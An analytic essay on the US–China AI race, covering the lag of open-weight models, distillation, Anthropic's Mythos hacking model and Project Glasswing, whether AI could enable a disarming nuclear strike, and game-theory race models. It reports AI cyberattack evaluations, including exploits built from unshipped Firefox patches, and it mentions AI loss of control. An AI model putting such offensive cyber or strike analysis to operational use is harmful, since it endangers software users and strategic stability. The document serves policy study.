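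A follower can also use distillation, which means training its model on the leader's model's answers to a great many questions. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes unauthorised distillation as one way Chinese developers have tried to make up for their shortage of chips. A White House memorandum of April 2026 maintained that models made this way match the original only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, and gave the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. To guard against distillation, leaders can check who their customers are and block suspicious accounts, or keep a model to themselves so that followers cannot query it.

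Finally, a developer may publish its model's weights, which lets anyone download the model. The top American models are closed, so this mostly spreads capability from Chinese companies to the rest of the world, including countries with no serious AI lab. Anyone with enough chips and skill could also try to improve a downloaded model through further training. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor and that all the improvement came from later training, which more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Developers cannot take back weights they have published, but they can delay the release. Z.ai did so for two weeks to test and strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

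Copying can bring a follower up to the last model it could see, steal or download. To get past the leader, it has to do its own research. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says they are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep moving to more valuable tasks. Its 2026 piece *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed labs might pull away by training directly on feedback from their users. A follower with few users could not easily copy that.

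### How long the lag has been

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by counting back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a closed model on public sale had an equal score. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, had 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323.

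Other groups make similar comparisons with different tests. Epoch AI uses its own capabilities index, and Barry applies a version of that index to hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, and *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

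| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability, December 2026 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general ability, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| AISI | Best open models, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
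| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

There is no clear trend in how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. On hacking, however, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. Mozilla's figures also suggest that open models are gaining, since the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. Simply extending both trends would close the gap in about eleven months, but I would not put much weight on two fitted lines.

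The measured gap between closed and open models can depend more on the choice of test than on the trend. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 71 days to match a score that a closed model first reached in May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, using other benchmarks, finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

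Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because Ergo is open and American, and Chinese companies may have better unreleased models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's GPU clusters, the linked chips that train and run AI models, and China had about 15%. Those figures are a year and a half old, and the US government has since allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, so the ratio may have changed. Still, China stayed within months of the frontier with perhaps a fifth of the American computing power, so following evidently takes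 much less computing power than leading.

### Why the lag can mislead

Benchmarks test one copy of a model at a time. If two countries have equally good models but one has five times as many chips, that country can run about five times as many copies. Their benchmark scores will show no gap, even though the extra copies are a serious advantage in work that many copies can share, such as searching software for flaws.

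The measured lag also depends on when companies release their models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leader holds its models for four months before release and a follower holds its models for one, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one. The measured lag can also be too long. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but published the weights in November, so the 64 days overstate how far behind Moonshot was.

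When a test becomes too easy, two models can both get nearly everything right even if one could do far harder work. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would help explain why open models do worse on private benchmarks. Short tests can also miss weaknesses that only appear in long tasks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on narrow hacking exercises and by almost seven on long simulated attacks, although AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations.

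Other flaws make followers look worse than they are. AISI did not optimise its set-up for open models and thinks it probably underestimates them slightly. Open models are also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model, which would be enough for some purposes.

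The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something new. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither side had got better or worse at research.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

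Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch found it much less clear that the model was a leap in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at 262% above their 2025 level, but they were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, learned of one minor flaw from Mythos Preview. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a researcher with early access said AI had already been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years".

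Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and repairs there were slow. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked it to slow down. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations.

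By November, Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws had 37,966 entries, 217 of them marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells security data and has been sceptical of the project from the start, and the ledger is far from complete, since Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than the whole ledger records. But VulnCheck also found that entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. It takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue, which would mean that part of the head start ran out before it was used.

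OpenAI was the first to catch up, or nearly. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that, about three weeks after the announcement, AISI found GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack in two runs out of ten, while Mythos had managed three. Epoch thinks this made the two models look closer than they were, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos and several of the benchmarks had become too easy. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of trend. By 23 June, however, a specialised version of GPT-5.5 was beating Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks, according to Axios. The lead over OpenAI therefore lasted between three and eleven weeks.

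It took longer for a comparable model to become available to everyone. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived". They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. If Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind is right, their claim overrates the model. GLM-5.3 is still dangerous in practice. Epoch researchers used it to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

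The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and the networks had no human defenders. Moonshot published Kimi's weights seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months after Mythos 5 came out.

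Neither model could break into AISI's hardest network, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models did so in every run they completed. By the time Moonshot caught up with where the American developers were in June, they had moved ahead again.

### Is China racing to the frontier?

How far a follower lags depends partly on how hard it is trying to catch up. Chinese policy documents are mostly about putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no target for AGI. Ruby Scanlon, a researcher at CNAS, says the Chinese government "was really pushing this diffusion agenda", meaning the spread of AI through the economy.

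The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 plan can support either reading. They call for seizing the commanding heights in industrial applications of AI, which is again about use, but also for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. China would need better chips whether it was racing for superintelligence or trying to run AI in every factory and hospital.

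Chinese companies sound more ambitious than the Chinese state. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal, and that September he called superintelligence its ultimate goal. This counts against jacquesthibs' impression that Chinese companies do not take superintelligence seriously. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Remler (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. If Chinese companies are distilling American models on the scale CNAS alleges, they care a good deal about staying close to the frontier.

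Chinese companies are spending less than American ones. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year alone. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, and Stanford University's AI Index put China's at $9.3 billion. These investment figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

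Some companies publish the weights of their best models. A government convinced that the first mover would gain a decisive advantage would be unlikely to allow this. But a company that is behind loses little by publishing, and it wins users abroad.

On balance, the evidence fits a Chinese state that puts adoption first and Chinese companies that chase the frontier as far as their chips allow. But a state that badly wanted to race and lacked the chips would look much the same. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models, or pooled the country's chips in a single project, that would be stronger evidence that it wanted to race.

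### If progress became several times faster

As with the two projects that started six months apart, the gap in capability can grow even if the lag in time stays the same. IAPS reports a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities now double every four months, down from every eight. According to AISI, open models were six to ten months behind the best closed models in 2025 and four to seven months behind in 2026. If the old doubling rate applied in 2025 and the new one in 2026, the best closed models went from about 1.7 to 2.4 times as capable as open ones to 2 to 3.4 times as capable. The followers may therefore have shortened their lag and still fallen further behind in capability.

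If AI progress in general speeds up, the same lag in months could mean a larger gap in capability. On Epoch's index, the average lag of four months in early 2026 equaled 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress were four times as fast, a four-month lag would equal 32 points.

The lag would shrink if the followers' research sped up too, but some delays would remain. Data centres take time to build, and a follower that depends on distillation has to wait until the leader releases something. If a leader keeps each model private for three months and a follower needs another three to learn from it, the lag is six months however fast the research goes. At four times today's pace, the leader would make two years' worth of progress at today's rate in that time. The lag therefore depends heavily on the leader's release policy. In 2026, followers could study most of the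 best American models soon after they appeared, but they could not count on that during an intelligence explosion.

The leader would have the same few months to use its lead. Glasswing's partners could find flaws very quickly, but a serious flaw in open-source software took two weeks on average to patch, and users then had to install the patch. Much of that work still depended on people, and a faster model alone would not have sped them up.

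## Can a large lead be turned into power over a nuclear-armed rival?

Conversion, or turning a lead in AI into power over others, is hardest against a state with nuclear weapons, because that state can still destroy its enemy's cities even if it has fallen behind in every other way. This requires a second-strike capability, the ability to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate with a devastating one. A rival that keeps this capability may grow poor or lose influence abroad, but it is not dominated, because nobody can safely threaten its territory or government. Whether a lead in AI could give a decisive advantage over China, Russia or the United States therefore depends largely on whether AI could take that capability away.

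Some proposed routes to dominance bypass the rival's nuclear arsenal through cyberattacks, swarms of autonomous weapons, or better strategy and persuasion. In others, the leader would counter the arsenal directly by finding and destroying the weapons, cutting them off from their commanders, or shooting down whatever the rival managed to launch.

### Going around the arsenal

Mitre described to the Senate a "wonder weapon", a cyber capability so good that its victim cannot strike back. The description drew on a paper written with a RAND colleague, Joel Predd. Mitre asked the senators to imagine an AI lab with the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. To dominate a great power, such a force would have to reach nearly all the systems that matter, hit them at about the same time, and leave the victim no other way of doing harm. The last condition is the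 hardest to meet, because the attack in Mitre's example would prevent a retaliatory cyberstrike but leave the victim with its missiles.

Many critical systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, and Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, sees no reliable way for an AI to cross that gap. Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but has not disabled the country. This is good evidence about the limits of human hackers but weaker evidence about AI, which in the Mythos case found serious flaws faster than people could repair them.

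Autonomous weapons require factories as well as software. Weapons do not survive long in a war between well-armed states, so Weisiger expects even a brilliant military to be limited by how fast it can replace them. Ukraine and Russia have also countered each other's drones with jamming and simple netting. *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe to argue that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and adds that slow progress in robotics may stop AI from producing these weapons quickly. Autonomous weapons might not even favour the country with the best models, since China makes most of the world's small drones. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) advises the American military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass and deception.

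A nuclear-armed state losing a war to a swarm of autonomous weapons could threaten to escalate, but it could not credibly make that threat over every small loss. *Against racing to AGI* warns that autonomous weapons might let a military cause havoc without obviously crossing a nuclear red line. The state leading in AI could gain a lot this way without threatening its rival's survival.

Better strategy is a less tangible advantage. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes traps, which are moves that look attractive for several steps and turn out badly only later. A state whose AI plans further ahead could set traps that its rival cannot see. Weisiger objects that opponents in a war learn to be unpredictable. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random will, on average, lose only a third of the rounds to a genius. War has more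 structure than that, so the better planner should win more often, but its victories would still involve risk. When Germany beat France in 1940, it relied on the French and British not noticing in time that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes. An AI might have picked the same plan as the best available, but the plan would still have been a gamble.

AI could bring dominance through persuasion only if it convinced soldiers, officials or voters to act against their core interests. Weisiger doubts that any message could do this, and expects people who suspect foreign AI propaganda to resist harder.

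### What a disarming strike would take

Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's whole nuclear arsenal a "splendid first strike". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed whether AI could make one possible. The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and silo and hit them almost simultaneously. It could not rehearse against the real targets, because a realistic test would look like the start of a war.

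To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, an attacker would need a near-perfect chance of destroying each launcher. Suppose the rival has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only 37% of the time, and on average one launcher survives. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, it needs about a 99.9% chance against each. Real chances would be linked, since one advance in sensing might expose every launcher and one overlooked method of concealment might hide a dozen. That makes complete success more likely than 37%, but a failure could leave many launchers intact.

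### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and the sea is full of other noises. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with other submarines. More sensitive equipment only partly solves the problem, because a system that flags fainter sounds also raises more false alarms.

Researchers disagree about whether this protection will last. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), which looked 30 years ahead, concluded that the advantages of missile submarines were likely to disappear. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive (listening) sonar improves detection. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary and considers a threat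 to submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely.

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) goes further and argues that new sensors will do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them. Sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant waters. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected seas close to shore, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can attack the forces hunting them. American submarines instead hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Stefanick expects all three fleets to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

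Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect than American ones and have less room to operate, so the United States has the better chance of exploiting a breakthrough. It came closer from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. According to Winter-Levy, even that never came near to making a splendid first strike possible. China is now trying to find submarines too. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a planned five-layer network that would run from the seabed to space. Beijing evidently thinks the search is worth paying for, which is some evidence against complacency, but the plan does not show that the network will find submarines.

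A forecast in years that is sound at today's pace of research could fail in an intelligence explosion. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would then have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old rate, and Stefanick's 20 years would have shrunk to two. The scenario is only an illustration, and if AI discovered a better sensor, thousands of them would still have to be put in the water.

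### Missiles on trucks

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud cover. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could sort through them to narrow the search. An attacker would then have a smaller area to bombard and so need fewer warheads.

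*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 MIT thesis, models the use of radar satellites to follow the trucks. Reliable tracking would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. A very rich state could afford that, but countermeasures are a greater difficulty because several are cheap or already available. Even without AI as good as the attacker's, a defender can stretch netting over roads, build decoys, drive faster or, in a crisis, attack the satellites.

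### Cutting off the commanders

An attacker could stop the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI might help track mobile command posts or break into networks. It would do little against bunkers 700 metres underground, which do not rely on a secret location for protection.

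Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and the hardest to assess. States spend heavily on separate networks and different software, and some of their systems are not digital. An attacker would probably need to stay inside those networks undetected for a long time, and could test its methods only on a model of a system it did not fully understand. A partial success might still be useful, since even a delay would give the attacker more time to hunt submarines and trucks.

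Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. These arrangements weaken the case for a strike against commanders, but loosening control over weapons also makes an accident more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects states to take fewer risks of this kind with AI if they are confident they could retaliate.

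### Shooting down what is left

Missile defence would let an attacker tolerate some mistakes. At present it might stop a single long-range missile but not a large salvo. The defender has less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them from decoys and hit them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy put the cost of a system that might cope with North Korea's arsenal at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. One reason for the expense, according to CSIS's *What Can 24 Satellites Do for U.S. Missile Defense?*, is that a country would need hundreds or thousands of satellites to hit missiles as they climb, even if they were launched from an area as small as North Korea.

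AI could help an attacker's missile defences predict trajectories and recognise decoys. But decoys usually cost less than interceptors, and a rival can disguise its missile tests so that the attacker's AI learns the wrong signs. The rival can also avoid these defences with weapons such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo in development with a supposed range of thousands of miles.

### The argument from cheap engineering

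*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a strong case that a large lead could threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been out of reach because it was too expensive, not because physics rules it out. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites, underwater drones to follow the submarines those satellites detect, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival could respond by building more missiles, but each one might cost the rival more to build than it would cost the leader to counter.

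Pimpale illustrates this with invented prices. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender. But the tenfold cut Pimpale forecasts would only make the two prices equal, before counting decoys. The leader would then have to win by outspending its rival, which is one reason an economic lead could matter even to a nuclear power.

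The tenfold cost cut is itself ambitious. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spent 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, 21% to 22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31% to 51% on the direct cost of what they sold. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, direct costs would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale expects savings there too, because much of a component's price covers design and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But such devices are made in small numbers. A factory making tens of thousands of interceptors already spreads the design cost over many units, so free design would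 save less on each.

Cheap engineering would still make some searches affordable that are too expensive today. MacDonald's satellites would cost tens of billions of dollars instead of hundreds of billions. But nets and decoys would remain cheap, and the laser satellites would need clear weather and could detect submarines only within about 200 metres of the surface. Pimpale therefore makes a stronger case that a leader could build these systems than that it could trust the results.

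### How much retaliation is enough?

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* judges that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and that dozens of warheads might survive. Many academics think a lead therefore couldn't be turned into power over a nuclear-armed rival, because no political aim is worth the loss of dozens of cities. American governments have long favored damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. If AI lowered the expected loss from twenty cities to two, a president's threats might become more believable, even if the president did not want to carry them out.

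How many losses a government would accept is a political judgement that technology cannot settle. Winter-Levy describes crises between nuclear powers as contests of nerve, in which the side that cares more can run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage on matters that Russia considers vital. A country with better AI would also have to persuade its own officials to act on the AI's findings. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons, with complete certainty, would believe it enough to act. Pimpale notes that more accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so make the decision to strike easier.

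Rapid progress could change all these conclusions, because a rival that can't adapt as fast as AI improves may be vulnerable for a time, even if it would eventually have found a countermeasure. Winter-Levy thinks some advances would be easy to miss. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or a seabed full of sensors and could start on countermeasures during deployment, but it might not notice that an AI had learned to extract much more information from images the leader already had. However, militaries are slow to rely on new tools, particularly when one mistake could lead to the destruction of several of their cities.

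### Conversion beyond the battlefield

CNAS names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Not all of them favour the leader. A state whose system escaped its control might be the first to suffer, and one whose AI put millions out of work might be busy keeping order at home. CNAS concludes that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. This is plausible but limited, because a state that applied AGI well might still dominate.

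Economic growth alone does not seem to give a country power over a nuclear-armed rival. By Winter-Levy's figures, the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, ten times the ratio that Sytsma used to mark an extreme gap between AI powers. Yet they cannot make North Korea give up what its government cares about most. Its nuclear arsenal and its border with China may both help explain why. The comparison suggests that economic dominance would bring control over a nuclear power only if it paid for a way to stop retaliation.

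In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the broader argument that spreading a general-purpose technology through an economy has mattered more for growth than inventing it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have uses almost everywhere. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, then one of the most advanced industries. The United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later Japan excelled in several branches of electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan did not overtake it.

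If AI follows this pattern, China's emphasis on adoption may be a better strategy than people in Silicon Valley think. The pattern may also hold for armies. Mitre told the Senate that, historically, adopting a new military technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, also considers assimilation more important than the technology itself. However, Ding's cases are few and concern economic leadership over decades, so they offer little evidence about a lead that might become dangerous within months.

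### Could superintelligence remove the bottlenecks?

A superintelligence might redesign the factory around itself and train the people who work there, which an electric motor could not do. It could also write the software that connects it to old systems, plan the new production lines and do the work of the engineers whom Ding thinks a country needs. On this view, adoption was slow in the past because people had to do the work, so history is a poor guide to a technology that could do it for them.

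This is a serious objection to Ding, but it is stronger for mental work than for anything that has to be built, tested or authorised. A disarming strike would need satellites, drones and interceptors, then doctrine and training, and finally a leader willing to risk the country on them. A government could avoid some of the delays in these steps by giving its AI more authority, but it would have to trust the AI to use that authority as intended. *Against racing to AGI* argues that an intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

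A rival with slightly older AI could also use it to speed up adoption or design better decoys. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt about leads over close followers applies here, because a superintelligence that looks unbeatable to a military planner in 2026 would face whatever the rival had by then. If lags stayed as short as in recent years, the rival's AI would be only months older, though in a fast enough intelligence explosion those months could mean a very large gap.

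### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, with some 30 bombers able to carry them. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 despite the monopoly, and the United States overcame the blockade mainly by flying in supplies. In May 1949 an American military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

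Sceptics see the American nuclear monopoly as a case where a state alone had the most powerful weapon in history and still could not dictate to its main rival. Restraint was part of the reason. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise attack, and did not want to be the aggressor in a new war. Believers in a decisive advantage can reply that the Americans were short of bombs and bombers, and that a state can copy software much faster than the Americans could make plutonium. Whether that reply holds depends again on the bottlenecks, since the hardware for a disarming strike would also take time to build.

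The American nuclear monopoly shows that a lead has to last long enough for the leader to build the new weapon in large numbers. By the time the United States had hundreds of bombs, the Soviet Union had the bomb too, with help from spies. We can't infer from this case what a less restrained government would have done, or what would have happened if each bomb had helped to design a better one.

### HMS Dreadnought

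Britain commissioned the battleship HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns, where most battleships had four, and its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than older battleships. It made every existing battleship second-rate, including those in Britain's own fleet, the world's largest. Germany commissioned its first comparable ship less than three years later, in October 1909. Britain still stayed ahead because it had the money and the shipyards to build more. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, Britain had 28 dreadnought battleships and Germany had 16.

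Inventing Dreadnought gave Britain a short lead, and British industry extended it, much as Ding would expect. Even the longer lead did not deter Germany from war in 1914. Dreadnought also shows that a breakthrough can wipe out the leader's older advantages. If AI made today's aircraft carriers and fighter jets obsolete, the United States would have the most to lose.

AI differs from battleships in secrecy and speed of progress. Any naval attaché could learn roughly what Dreadnought was, whereas a government might keep a new model secret inside a data centre. Battleships also improved slowly enough for a navy three years behind to recover. The British government estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate, a delay as long as Germany's would amount to more than eight doublings.

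## How does belief in a decisive advantage change an arms race?

Governments must decide how fast to develop AI before anyone knows whether a lead would be decisive, so they act on what they believe, and their rivals respond to what they do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider an all-out race a serious risk to American security if it is driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. That expectation could start a race even if it is mistaken.

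Most work on this question uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The models cannot predict how likely a disaster is, because they leave out most of politics and nobody has measured the quantities in them. They are more useful for finding out which beliefs matter and why a state that would prefer to be careful might race anyway.

### A race in which safety costs time

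*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that later researchers have built on. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each starts with a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

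Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Hatred can make e high, but so can a technology that would make the loser much less secure, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two bitter rivals developing fighter jets have little reason to cut corners on safety, because coming second would do them little harm. A state that expects the first mover to gain a decisive advantage has an e close to 1.

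Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning goes up by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, where s is the safety level. But each of the n teams already wins one race in n, and in those races the cut makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

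s = μ / (e × n).

Teams therefore take fewer precautions when enmity is high or there are many competitors. They take more when μ is high, because skill then matters more than haste. If the formula gives a value above one, they take every precaution.

The table gives the percentage chance of a disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 1. At that value, the most capable team possible, if it takes every precaution, scores the same as the least capable team possible if it takes none.

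| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will seldom win, so it gives up little by cutting its precautions and improves its odds. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so a narrow lead leaves little room for precautions. In every row of the table, teams are safest with no information about capability. But full information can be safer than partial information, as it is in the rows with an enmity of 0.5.

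More teams usually make an arms race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will transform the world and that the team with the best score always wins. The teams in their model cannot agree to slow down, so the model shows how racing erodes safety but not when two states might avoid a race.

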